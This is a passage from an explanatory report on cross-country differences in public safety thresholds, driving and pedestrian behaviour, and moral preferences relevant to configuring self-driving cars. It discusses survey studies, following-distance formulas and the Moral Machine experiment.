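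There is also a good argument for an absolute limit. Under a relative limit, a developer could leave its best sensors out of the cars it sells in B and still pass. People in B could fairly ask why a company should be allowed to kill them at four times the rate it is allowed in A, just because human drivers in B are worse. A relative limit also has to change as human driving improves, so it doesn't give developers a fixed target.

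Regulators could address both objections by requiring the same equipment and software quality in every country and judging the car's death rate against that of careful drivers on local roads. Developers could not then sell an inferior car in B, and B would not have to wait until its roads were as safe as A's before allowing the car.

### How safe people say it must be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, put the question to 499 people in China, who according to Tech Wire Asia's *How safe is ‘safe enough’ for self-driving cars?* all lived in the city of Tianjin. They didn't ask anyone for a multiple. Each person saw a series of death rates, from one death a year per thousand people to one per ten million, and said whether each was acceptable. Half the sample judged human-driven traffic and the other half self-driving traffic. The share of people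 who found a rate easy to accept, or fully acceptable, fell in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale:

share accepting = a − b × log(death rate)

The researchers fitted one line for each type of vehicle and used it to find the death rate that a given share of people, such as half, would accept. Half of the Chinese respondents accepted 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human drivers but only 0.5 from self-driving vehicles, a ratio of about four. Averaged over shares from 30% to 80%, the ratio was 4.7.

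Liu, Wang and Vincent then asked 549 South Koreans the same question in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, and the average ratio for deaths was 5.5. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for damage to property it was 3.5 in both. The paper summarises the results for deaths as "4–5 times as safe", although the Korean average is a little higher. This is the most direct evidence on whether people in different countries demand different ratios, and it shows no large difference for deaths.

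In absolute terms, the Koreans accepted more risk than the Chinese. Half of the Koreans accepted 2.2 deaths per million from self-driving vehicles, more than four times the Chinese figure. At the time, road crashes killed 85 people per million a year in South Korea and, by a World Health Organization estimate, 188 in China. A rule that self-driving vehicles be "four times as safe" would therefore have allowed 21 deaths per million in South Korea and 47 in China, even though the Chinese respondents wanted the stricter limit.

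Neither country's absolute figures can be taken literally, though. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept human driving only if it were about 90 times safer than it was, yet presumably most of them still travelled by road. The ratio should be more reliable, because this kind of strictness affects the answers about both vehicles. But it depends heavily on how steeply acceptance falls as the death rate rises. Suppose acceptance falls by 15 percentage points each time the death rate rises tenfold. If acceptance of self-driving vehicles is 10 points lower at any given rate, that modest gap produces a ratio of 4.6. When people can't easily tell one in 100,000 from one in a million, their acceptance falls more slowly and the ratio is larger. The samples also weren't representative, because interviewers approached people in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations.

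Liu and colleagues tried to check the multiple with 120 more Koreans, who read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They rated its risk as acceptable as that of an ordinary taxi with an average driver (4.61 and 4.62 on a ten-point scale). This is consistent with a multiple of five. But a self-driving taxi only as safe as the average driver scored just about half a point lower than the ordinary taxi, and the researchers didn't test anything in between, so a taxi twice as safe might have done just as well as one five times as safe.

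American respondents also wanted a high level of safety. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 people in total. In the first, 1,745 people used a slider to say how much safer than the average human a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half were asked about a self-driving car and the rest about a car with an Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of accidents. The second and third studies measured safety by rank among drivers instead of accidents avoided. In the third, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

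That 79% can't be compared directly with the Asian results. A car five times as safe has 80% fewer accidents, but a driver who is safer than 79% of other drivers doesn't necessarily have 79% fewer accidents than average. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in the first study confused the two scales. The American and Asian studies both show that people want a safety margin, but they can't show which group wants the larger one.

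British results suggest that the safety margin people require also depends on what they are agreeing to. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 37% of people in the UK would use an autonomous vehicle as safe as a careful and competent driver, 57% would use one slightly safer and about three-quarters would use one much safer. In a second survey, the share who would support a widespread introduction almost doubled if the vehicles would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. Many Britons would let the vehicles onto the road for a 10% improvement that would convince few Americans to ride in one, probably more because riding and permitting are different decisions than because of nationality.

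### Why people ask more of a machine

Dread is the obvious explanation. Liu and colleagues tested it by asking 292 Chinese students, and then 273 Korean students, to imagine a taxi ride either with a human driver or in a self-driving car. They told the students that the driver or the car was exactly as safe as the average driver. In both countries, students felt much more fear and dread about the self-driving car, trusted it somewhat less and were slightly less willing to accept the risk.

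The researchers then estimated how much of the effect passed through trust and how much through dread. They calculated the trust part by multiplying the drop in trust that the self-driving car causes by the change in risk acceptance that goes with each point of trust. In China, risk acceptance was 0.73 points lower for the self-driving car, and lower trust accounted for 0.48 of that. Dread had no clear effect. The Korean pattern was similar but weaker, with trust accounting for 0.22 of a 0.56-point gap. In both countries, the part that neither feeling explained was at least as large as the part explained by trust, though it was too uncertain to be statistically significant. The paper's conclusion that trust rather than dread explains the lower acceptance of risk is therefore a bit too strong.

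Dread mattered much more when the Korean students were asked whether they would ride. It accounted for 1.19 points of a gap of about 1.5, and trust for 0.39. The taxi that was five times as safe as the ordinary one still frightened people considerably more. A good safety record might therefore persuade people that the risk is acceptable but leave them too frightened to get in.

Low trust can be reasonable. The students had only the researchers' word that the self-driving car was as safe as a human driver, and someone who only half believes that has good reason to want a safer car. The experiments measured trust but didn't vary it, so they can't distinguish doubt about the safety figures from dislike of the machine.

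The passengers in these experiments weren't driving in either version, yet they preferred the human driver at equal levels of safety. This weakens the explanation that people object to autonomous cars because they lose control. Passengers may still feel that they could tell a taxi driver to slow down, but neither group of researchers tested that.

People also tend to think they drive better than average, which gives them little reason to switch to a car that is only slightly better than average. In the second study by Shariff and colleagues, the median American claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, and people who rated themselves higher also demanded safer self-driving cars. To test whether one caused the other, Shariff and colleagues told half of the 1,925 participants in their third study about this common illusion. Those participants' ratings of their own safety fell from 73 to 61,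 and they demanded less of human drivers but not significantly less of self-driving cars. Overconfidence about one's own driving is therefore probably not the main reason people hold self-driving cars to such a high standard.

The same paper discusses betrayal, the special anger people feel when a safety device hurts someone, but the three studies didn't test it. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) credits Shariff and colleagues with tracing the high demands to moral outrage at machines, which goes further than their experiments did. It makes a better point about the field, which is that researchers usually ask how risky people find the machine and seldom ask how risky they find the drivers around them. People's views of other drivers could matter a great deal in a country like B.

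### What predicts acceptance in South Korea and China

*Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2025) uses a July 2019 survey of 2,000 South Koreans. Acceptance depended on perceived risk, knowledge, the image people had of the technology, and "conditional value", meaning how respondents would feel about the cars if they themselves were taxi drivers. The effect of perceived benefit varied with conditional value. The researchers also measured trust, but they don't list it among the influences in their summary.

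This is compatible with the taxi experiments, because Park and colleagues studied trust in AI-based robots in general, while Liu and colleagues asked how much people trusted one particular car's driving. Someone can distrust robots in general and still trust a taxi they have watched go up and down their street for a year.

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 412 people in China for *Top-down norms and psychological empowerment*. The strongest direct influence on acceptance was what they call behavioural empowerment, roughly the feeling that the car makes you more capable, stays under your control and brings real benefits. Its effect was about twice that of understanding the technology and three times that of feeling good about it. Other people's expectations also influenced acceptance, partly through these feelings.

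Liao and colleagues interpret the last result as a Chinese "top-down" mechanism, in which people follow the government, the media and society. Official endorsement may well help, but their concept of social expectations also includes family and friends, so the result doesn't isolate the government's effect. A single-country study like this one can show what distinguishes supporters from opponents within China, but even a strong effect there wouldn't show that it is stronger than in Germany, because nobody asked Germans the same questions.

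Surveying several countries in one study helps only if the samples are large enough. Tolbert and Nojoumian (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars*, gave the same questionnaire to people in the United States, Germany and Panama, but the Panamanian sample had only 41 people, so its percentages have a margin of error of about 15 points. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), which covers 17 countries, warns that when the same questionnaire measures both acceptance and its supposed cause, people who tick high numbers throughout will make the two look related. This problem also affects the Korean and Chinese surveys.

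### The cost of waiting

If regulators used the survey answers as their safety threshold, they would keep out cars that could already save lives. Kalra and Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, compared allowing autonomous vehicles on American roads when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Shariff and colleagues report that the early start would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years, because the cars would begin saving lives sooner and would improve faster by gaining experience on real roads.

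Liu and colleagues take the opposing view that a lenient policy may backfire, because early crashes could turn the public against the technology. There is some evidence of such a backlash. The American Automobile Association found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in an autonomous vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, shortly after the fatal Uber crash.

An invented example shows how long a backlash would have to last to cancel the benefit of introducing autonomous vehicles early. Suppose they could take over driving that now kills 1,000 people a year, and would improve steadily from 10% to 90% safer over ten years of use. Introducing them now would save an average of 500 lives a year, or 5,000 over the decade. Once they are 90% safer, they would save 900 lives a year, so a backlash would have to keep them off the road for more than five and a half years to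 cancel the earlier gain. By 2022 fewer Americans were afraid than before the crash, so a delay that long isn't the most likely outcome, though a ban could outlast the fear behind it. The example also assumes that the cars learn from being on the road. If they would improve just as fast in simulation and on test tracks, fewer lives would be lost by waiting.

Regulators don't have to set a safety threshold high enough to persuade everyone to ride, because people who want a safer car can wait for one. Pedestrians and cyclists are exposed to the risk as soon as the cars are allowed on the road, so a low threshold is easier to defend if the regulator also checks, as the British principles propose, that the risk to people outside the car doesn't rise.

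## Setting how the vehicle yields, merges and overtakes

Two autonomous cars with the same crash rate can drive very differently. One might wait at a junction until the road is almost empty, while the other pulls out into the first gap that is long enough. Which car annoys or frightens people depends on how they are used to human drivers behaving, which varies between countries.

### What pedestrians do

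Traffic law is a poor guide to who goes first in practice. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions for AI driving models, includes the case of a pedestrian waiting at a crossing without traffic lights in Britain, the United States, China, Japan, Singapore and India. The pedestrian has priority in all six countries, but the designers note that compliance is mixed in China and weak in India. Their model answer for Britain is to slow down early and stop before anyone steps out. For the United States, it is to give way if the pedestrian intends to cross and to stop if the pedestrian is entering the crossing. These are the designers' judgements, so an engineer would still have to measure how drivers behave.

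*Pedestrian Behavior in Japan and Germany*, by Hell, Sprenger and colleagues, cites studies in which 2 to 7% of Japanese pedestrians crossed on red, compared with 5.8 to 39% of Germans. The 39% comes from the second half of crossings with an island in the middle. On the first half, only 3.1% of Germans crossed on red, which is within the Japanese range. The fine is roughly €160 in Japan and €5 to €10 in Germany, but Hell and colleagues think penalties have only a minor effect.

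France and Japan differ more clearly. *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossings* (2018), one of several studies comparing the two, covered three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. According to Hell and colleagues, the French started crossing on red in 55% of cases and the Japanese in 1.5%. Other people waiting at the kerb reduced red-light crossing by up to 70% in Japan and by 37% in France. Japanese pedestrians who crossed on red were more likely to freeze, turn back or speed up (10%, against 5% in France). A car trained in Strasbourg to expect a crowd to follow the first person out might brake unnecessarily in Nagoya. It would also be less prepared for someone who stops halfway.

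Gap acceptance, meaning the shortest gap in traffic that a person will use, seems to differ enormously. Hell and colleagues give 5 to 6 seconds for Germany, 9 for France and 16 for Japan. If cars pass at random at an average rate of λ per second, a pedestrian who needs a gap of τ seconds waits on average

(e^(λτ) − 1) / λ − τ

seconds. With one car every ten seconds (λ = 0.1), someone who needs 5.5 seconds waits about 2 seconds and someone who needs 16 waits about 24. With one car every five seconds, the waits are about 5 and 102 seconds. It is hard to believe that people in Japan routinely stand at the kerb for a minute and a half on a moderately busy road.

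The Japanese figure may instead be an average of the gaps people used, including some very long ones. In random traffic with one car every ten seconds, people who take any gap longer than 6 seconds use gaps averaging 16 seconds, because a gap that has reached 6 seconds lasts another ten on average. The German and Japanese figures could then describe the same behaviour. The comparison between France and Japan is sounder, since one study measured both, but it would still depend on how busy the roads were. In the same study, Japanese women needed 19 seconds and Japanese men 11, a bigger difference than between the two countries.

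The method of measurement also affects the results. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a study of one type of crossing in Virginia, where the critical gap was 5.1 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in virtual reality. In another virtual-reality study, in Puerto Rico, people accepted 4.5 seconds. Hell and colleagues found no direct comparison of Germans and Japanese when they wrote their review, but they have since run a virtual-reality study in both countries. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) cites that study and investigates whether a model trained in one country also works in the other.

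A model trained on pedestrians in one country could be dangerous in another because walking speeds differ. Hell and colleagues report that Japanese pedestrians often speed up in the second half of a crossing, to between 2.5 and 3.5 metres per second, probably because a flashing green light signals them to hurry. Most Germans walk at a steady 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second. If a German has 3.5 metres left to walk, a car trained on Japanese crossings would predict a clear road in about 1.2 seconds, but the pedestrian would need about 2.5.

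Dashcam footage allows comparisons across many more countries. Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy (2025), in *Pedestrian Planet*, ran object-detection software on 4,122 hours of YouTube videos from 233 countries and territories. The software counted a crossing when a person moved from one side of the frame to the other, and estimated distances from the average height of people in that country. The worldwide average crossing speed was 1.20 metres per second, and the highest national average was China's, at 1.69. The high Japanese speeds above are therefore probably typical of certain crossings with flashing signals rather than of Japan as a whole, though Alam and colleagues also discarded speeds above 2.5 metres per second.

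Pedestrians waited an average of 3.2 seconds before starting to cross, and the average in Qatar was 6.4 seconds. The averages for Bangladesh and the Netherlands were almost identical, at 3.42 and 3.40 seconds, but they don't show whether people were waiting for a gap or for a driver to stop. A car that copies Dutch drivers could therefore still confuse pedestrians in Dhaka.

Alam and colleagues also looked for explanations of why crossing speed differs between countries. It correlated at 0.18 with road deaths and −0.19 with income inequality, so each accounts for 3 to 4% of the variation. They compared 17 variables in 124 countries and territories, and about seven of the 136 possible pairs of variables would reach correlations of this size by chance alone. *Understanding global pedestrian behaviour in 4965 cities with dashcam videos on YouTube*, a larger analysis by Alam, Martens and colleagues,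 uses 12,260 hours of footage and reports statistically significant differences linked to wealth, road deaths and age. With that much footage, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. Counting how often drivers give way in the same videos would be more useful to someone setting a yielding rule.

### What drivers and passengers want

People may want a machine to drive differently from local drivers, so copying those drivers is not necessarily right. Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics*, tested this with 27 people in a British driving simulator and 32 in a German one. Each person merged onto a motorway next to another car, then drove along it while another car merged. The other car sped up to 130 km/h, held its speed or slowed to 50 km/h. In half the trials, a turquoise light band marked the other car as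 automated.

When the other car was joining, both groups thought the safest and most cooperative thing it could do was slow down and merge behind them. The effect was very large. Among the British, the car's behaviour accounted for 58% of the variation in ratings of danger and 62% in ratings of cooperation, after setting aside other sources of variation (partial eta squared). When the participants were joining, the Germans found a car that slowed down for them the most cooperative. The British had no clear preference, and the car's behaviour accounted for only 6% of the variation in their ratings of danger and 9% in their ratings of cooperation, by the same measure.

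Ehrhardt and colleagues conclude that the differences between British and German drivers are small enough for automated cars to drive the same way in both countries. But when a joining car slowed down, about a third of the British drivers braked so sharply that it ended up in front of them. None of the Germans did. Both groups rated slowing down as the best manoeuvre for the joining car, but in Britain it can leave two cars slowing down for each other. The British drivers also had three collisions with joining cars, all when the other car held its speed alongside them.

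The British and German results may differ for reasons other than nationality. The British simulator had a two-lane slip road and the German one a single lane, as is usual in each country, and the two groups used different equipment. The light band had little effect on either group, though British drivers rated a joining car marked with it as somewhat more cooperative, and German drivers left more room around such a car. The samples were too small for either result to justify a national setting.

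After the drive, people's stated preferences partly contradicted their ratings. The British said they would most like a joining car to accelerate, although they had rated slowing down highest in the simulator. The Germans said they wanted a car already on the motorway to accelerate or hold its speed, although in the simulator they had preferred it to slow down. Answers to written questions about driving style may therefore be unreliable.

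*Cross-cultural differences in the acceptance of decisions of automated vehicles* (2021), by Edelmann, Stümper and Petzoldt, reports an online experiment in China, Germany, Japan and the United States. Participants read four short texts in which an automated car either overtook or stayed in its lane, hindering another driver a lot or a little. Germans and Americans rejected decisions that hindered someone a lot, but preferred overtaking when the hindrance was small. Japanese participants rejected decisions that hindered others. Chinese participants accepted all four decisions about equally.

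If those answers reflect what people want on the road, an overtaking rule that allows slight hindrance would suit Germany and the United States but not Japan. The Chinese result is harder to use because people there may not mind what the car decides, or they may be reluctant to criticise it in a questionnaire. Respondents also read a short text, so they had to imagine for themselves how much a "high" hindrance slows the other driver.

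Passengers seem to want a car that is more cautious than they are. In *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars*, Tolbert and Nojoumian (2026) looked more closely at their survey of 50 people in the United States, 66 in Germany and 41 in Panama. Respondents answered seven questions about speed, lane changes, overtaking and similar habits, once about themselves and once about how a self-driving car should behave. Scores run from 0 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive).

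| | Own driving (mean) | Preferred car (mean) | Typical difference for one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Germany | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Panama | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Across the three countries, the typical difference was 0.07, equivalent to one step down on two of the seven questions. The effect size, measured as a rank correlation, was 0.38 overall and 0.54 in Germany, but only 0.13 in the United States. A developer therefore can't rely on this study to claim that Americans want a car that drives more cautiously than they do.

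Trust in AI seems to matter at least as much as nationality. People who distrusted AI, or were neutral, wanted a car that drove 0.125 more cautiously than they did, while those who trusted it wanted one that drove as they did. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether trust grows with experience. If it does, a setting that suits nervous first-time passengers could irritate them a year later.

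Panamanians preferred a more conservative car than Americans or Germans did, with small to medium effects (Cliff's delta of 0.35 and 0.31, where 0 means the two groups overlap completely). Neither difference is statistically significant after the strictest correction for the number of comparisons. Tolbert and Nojoumian recruited most of the Panamanians through local contacts. The Panamanians described themselves as the most careful drivers of the three groups, although their country has a serious road-safety problem, so some may have been describing how they ought to drive.

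Even people who answer honestly may be wrong about which driving style they would enjoy. Tolbert and Nojoumian cite a simulator experiment by Basu and colleagues in which people said they wanted a car that drove like them. They chose a style they believed was their own, but it was much more cautious than their real driving. A test ride would therefore be better than a questionnaire for choosing a default. However, it would measure only the passenger's opinion, and a gentle ride may infuriate the driver behind.

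### Taking advantage of a polite machine

If people know that a cautious car will always give way, they can push in front of it, and some may feel freer to do that to a machine than to a person. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues tested this in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) with 600 people in Japan, comparing them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Participants played one game for small sums of money, knowing whether they faced another person or an AI agent. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same position had.

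In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points each, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

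| Share who cooperated (%) | With a human | With an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66 | 56 |
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41 | 42 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49 | 36 |

The second player in the Trust game already knows that the first has cooperated, so taking the 100 points is exploitation, not just self-protection. Two-thirds of the Americans did this to the AI, compared with a quarter who did it to a person. 83% of them had predicted that the AI would cooperate, so they didn't expect worse behaviour from it than from a person. First players trusted the AI 79% of the time in Japan and 78% in the United States, at least as often as they trusted a human.

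The evidence from Japan is weaker than suggested by the paper's summary, which describes exploitation of machines as absent there. Japanese second players cooperated ten percentage points less with the AI than with a human, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Across both games, counting only second players and people who expected cooperation, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. Karpus and colleagues calculate that if an effect of that size were real, their study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it.

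There is better evidence that the gap between cooperation with humans and with AI is smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the Trust game, the odds of cooperating with an AI relative to a human were 3.9 times as high in Japan as in the United States (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 10.6). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among people who expected cooperation, the ratio was 1.8, but the interval of 0.5 to 5.9 is compatible with no difference. The evidence for a difference between the two countries therefore comes mostly from about 280 second players in the Trust game.

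After each game, players rated six emotions from 0 to 6. Japanese players who had exploited an AI reported average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 among Americans. Americans who had exploited a person reported 1.5, while Japanese players felt about as guilty whether they had exploited a person or an AI. Guilt may therefore keep people in Japan from exploiting machines, but players rated it only after they had chosen and seen the outcome. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that Japanese players may worry more about their reputation or be more likely to imagine a human who benefits from the machine's points.

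No human benefited from those points, whereas a robotaxi usually has a passenger who will be late. The games were also anonymous and lasted one round, while a driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi does it in public, in view of its cameras, and may meet another one at the next junction.

The payoffs on a road can also differ. Karpus and colleagues compare the Prisoner's Dilemma to two drivers meeting where a broken-down lorry has narrowed the road. If both push on, both have to stop and lose time. If a pedestrian and a car both push on at a crossing, the pedestrian may die. He therefore has a strong reason to wait, unless he is sure the car will stop. A car known for always stopping removes that reason, whether or not he would feel guilty about holding it up.

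An older experiment also casts doubt on the contrast between the countries. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) had 468 Americans and 477 Japanese play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against what they believed was a person or a machine. Everyone actually played against the same script, which copied the player's previous move and had a virtual face that looked typically American or Japanese.

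When the face came from the other culture, people cooperated 41% of the time with supposed humans and 34% with machines. The gap disappeared when the face came from their own culture, or when it showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after taking advantage of the player. Japanese and American participants didn't differ significantly in any of this. People may behave differently over twenty rounds with a face than in one round without, but if the Japanese generally treated machines like people, de Melo and Terada should have found some sign of it.

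People who like driverless cars won't necessarily be polite to them. In surveys, Chinese respondents are among the keenest on the technology, but Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle in traffic than a human-driven one. Karpus and colleagues suggest that if their own results hold on real roads, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York. Several American cities already have them, so a willingness to exploit machines has evidently not been enough to keep the taxis off the road.

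### Keeping a distance when others cut in

The distance a car keeps from the one in front shows how caution can invite exploitation. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them gives the shortest distance at which a car can follow another without hitting it, even if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

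d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here d is the distance in metres, vᵣ is the speed of the following car and v_f that of the car in front. The response time ρ is how long the following car takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate in that time. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

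Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. With a response time of 1 second,

d = 15 + 1 + 17² / 8 − 15² / 16 ≈ 38 metres

and with a response time of 0.5 seconds,

d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 16² / 8 − 15² / 16 ≈ 26 metres.

In dense traffic, another driver now moves a 4.5-metre car into the middle of the gap and continues at 15 metres per second. This leaves too short a distance, so the rule requires the following car to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the distance is safe again.

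| | Response time 1 s | Response time 0.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance kept | 38 m | 26 m |
| Distance left after the other car cuts in | 17 m | 11 m |
| Speed when the distance is safe again | 39 km/h | 42 km/h |
| Ground lost once the full gap is restored | 21 m | 15 m |

Losing 21 metres delays the passenger by only 1.4 seconds, so even 20 such incidents on one trip would add less than half a minute. The braking is a bigger problem. Each time, the car slows by 15 km/h for a reason the driver behind may not have noticed, and then opens up another tempting gap. The longer distance also reduces the number of cars a full lane can carry at this speed, from about 1,790 an hour at 26 metres apart to about 1,270 at 38 metres.

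How often this happens depends on the gaps that local drivers accept. If they only move into gaps of at least 30 metres, they will repeatedly cut in front of the first car but not the second. If they regularly use gaps of 20 metres, they will cut in front of both, so the shorter distance helps less.

A developer can't simply pick a response time of 0.5 seconds for countries where people drive close together, because the formula's guarantee holds only if the car's sensors, computer and brakes can respond that quickly. The formula also gives 26 metres if the response time stays at 1 second and the car is set to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4. This is a choice between comfort and space, because the car would have to brake harder whenever someone cut in. Braking strength is therefore a better candidate for a local parameter than response time.

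### Too timid or too assertive

An overly cautious car can get stuck even when nobody is trying to exploit it. The formula for a waiting pedestrian also applies to a car turning across a stream of traffic. If a car comes past every 2.5 seconds on average, a driver who needs a gap of 5 seconds waits about 11 seconds, while a robotaxi set to wait for a gap of 8 seconds waits about 51 seconds. This also delays the cars behind it, and some of their drivers will try to squeeze past, so the extra caution can endanger other people. Complaints about robotaxis blocking the road suggest that this problem also occurs in practice.

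An assertive car may be able to use a gap of 4 seconds safely because it reacts quickly, but an oncoming driver doesn't know that and may brake or swerve. A passenger who wanted the car to drive more gently than he does may not ride in one again. Assertiveness can also conflict with the law. If most drivers in a city ignore people waiting at a crossing, a car that copies them fits in but breaks the law every time. A developer can defend adapting to local habits only where the law allows them, for example in how early to brake or how long to wait for someone who isn't moving.

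Some of these conflicts arise only because people can't tell what the car is about to do. Hell and colleagues suggest that if pedestrians in Japan do need more time to feel safe, an automated car there may need to show more clearly that it is yielding, by braking more noticeably or using lights and sounds. Developers have also tried adding new signals to the outside of the car.

A virtual-reality experiment with 82 people in California, Germany and Shanghai compared two signals, a pulsing light band and a display with icons, with no signal. People stood at the roadside and pressed a button when they thought they knew whether an approaching car would give way. When the car was going to give way, the light band raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 87% in the United States and from 64% to 86% in Germany (effect sizes r of 0.56 and 0.42). In China neither signal significantly changed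 accuracy, though both made people quicker to answer.

When the car was not going to stop, the open-hand icon reduced correct answers in the United States from 93% to 69%, and the light band reduced them in Germany from 97% to 83%. Some pedestrians evidently took a warning to stay back as an invitation to cross. A signal that appears only when the car is already giving way avoids this mistake, at least in countries where people have shown they understand it.

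The light band may have helped mainly because it came early. It lit up when the car was 40 metres away and travelling at 40 km/h, but the car didn't start braking until it was 20 metres away. If the car had started braking at 40 metres and stopped in the same place, it could have braked less than half as hard and would have arrived less than two seconds later. People in all three countries might have understood this earlier braking without learning what a light means.

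## Measuring whose life people would spare

When a self-driving car can't avoid hurting someone, its settings determine who gets hurt, even if its engineers never considered such a case. Researchers describe cases like this to people and ask whom they would spare. Most of the evidence on how the answers differ between countries comes from a single website.

### How the Moral Machine worked

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report results from a website they opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. The website showed visitors two possible outcomes of the same crash and asked, "What should the self-driving car do?" In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its own passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors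 clicked on the outcome they preferred.

The scenarios varied nine attributes. Six described the possible victims: whether they were people or pets, how many there were, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. Two focused on each of the six attributes of the victims, and the software drew the remaining one entirely at random. In a dilemma about age, for example, one group was young and the other old, and the software chose the situation at random. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20 that included criminals, doctors and pregnant women. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone would have seen the same one twice.

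By December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions, or about 17 per person. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Their national samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people.

Visitors to the game knew for certain who each character was, such as a doctor or a homeless person, and who would die. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they had to leave out uncertainty to keep the project manageable.

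### What an effect of 0.49 means

The main result for each attribute is its average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that people spare a character when one attribute changes, averaged over all the others. If people choose 1,000 times between a young group and an old one, and spare the young 745 times and the old 255 times, the effect of being young is

0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49

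which is the value Awad and colleagues found worldwide. An effect of 0 would mean that people spared both groups equally often, and an effect of 1 that they always spared the young. Because the software assigned the situation at random, the old were no more likely than the young to be jaywalking or to be in the car's path, so those influences cancel out.

Worldwide, people preferred the following, from the strongest effect to the weakest:

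1. sparing humans rather than pets
2. sparing more lives rather than fewer
3. sparing the young rather than the old
4. sparing people who cross legally rather than jaywalkers
5. sparing people of higher social status
6. sparing the fit
7. sparing women
8. sparing pedestrians rather than passengers
9. letting the car stay on course rather than swerve

Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. People were most likely to spare a baby in a pushchair, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. A girl's chance of being spared was 15 percentage points higher than an adult's. People were less likely to spare criminals than dogs, but more likely to spare them than cats.

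The averaging can hide large differences between situations. Suppose people spare a child rather than an old man 90% of the time when the old man is jaywalking, but 59% of the time when the child is jaywalking. If the website shows both cases equally often, people spare the child in 74.5% of choices and the effect is again 0.49. On a street where the child is usually the one who runs out, people would spare the child closer to 59% of the time.

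People seem to do more than add up the value of each character when they choose whom to spare. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, reanalysed 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about pedestrians. They built a model that gave each type of character a fixed value, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. A neural network predicted people's choices better than this model, but the researchers closed most of the gap by adding principles for cases in which the two groups differ in, for example, age or sex.

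An effect of 0.49 also doesn't mean that 74.5% of people favour the young. The effect would be the same if 49% of respondents always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age, sparing young and old equally often. Readers therefore can't tell from the AMCE whether people in general mildly prefer the young or half of them think age is irrelevant.

### Three clusters of countries

To find countries with similar preferences, Awad and colleagues first standardised the nine effects. For each attribute they calculated

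z = (country's effect − average of all countries) / standard deviation

and then measured how far apart two countries were across all nine z-scores. A program joined the most similar countries, then the most similar groups, and so on. Three large clusters emerged:

- Western: North America and much of Europe, including Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox countries
- Eastern: Japan, China, Taiwan and other countries in East Asia, together with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
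- Southern: Latin America, France and some territories that were once under French leadership

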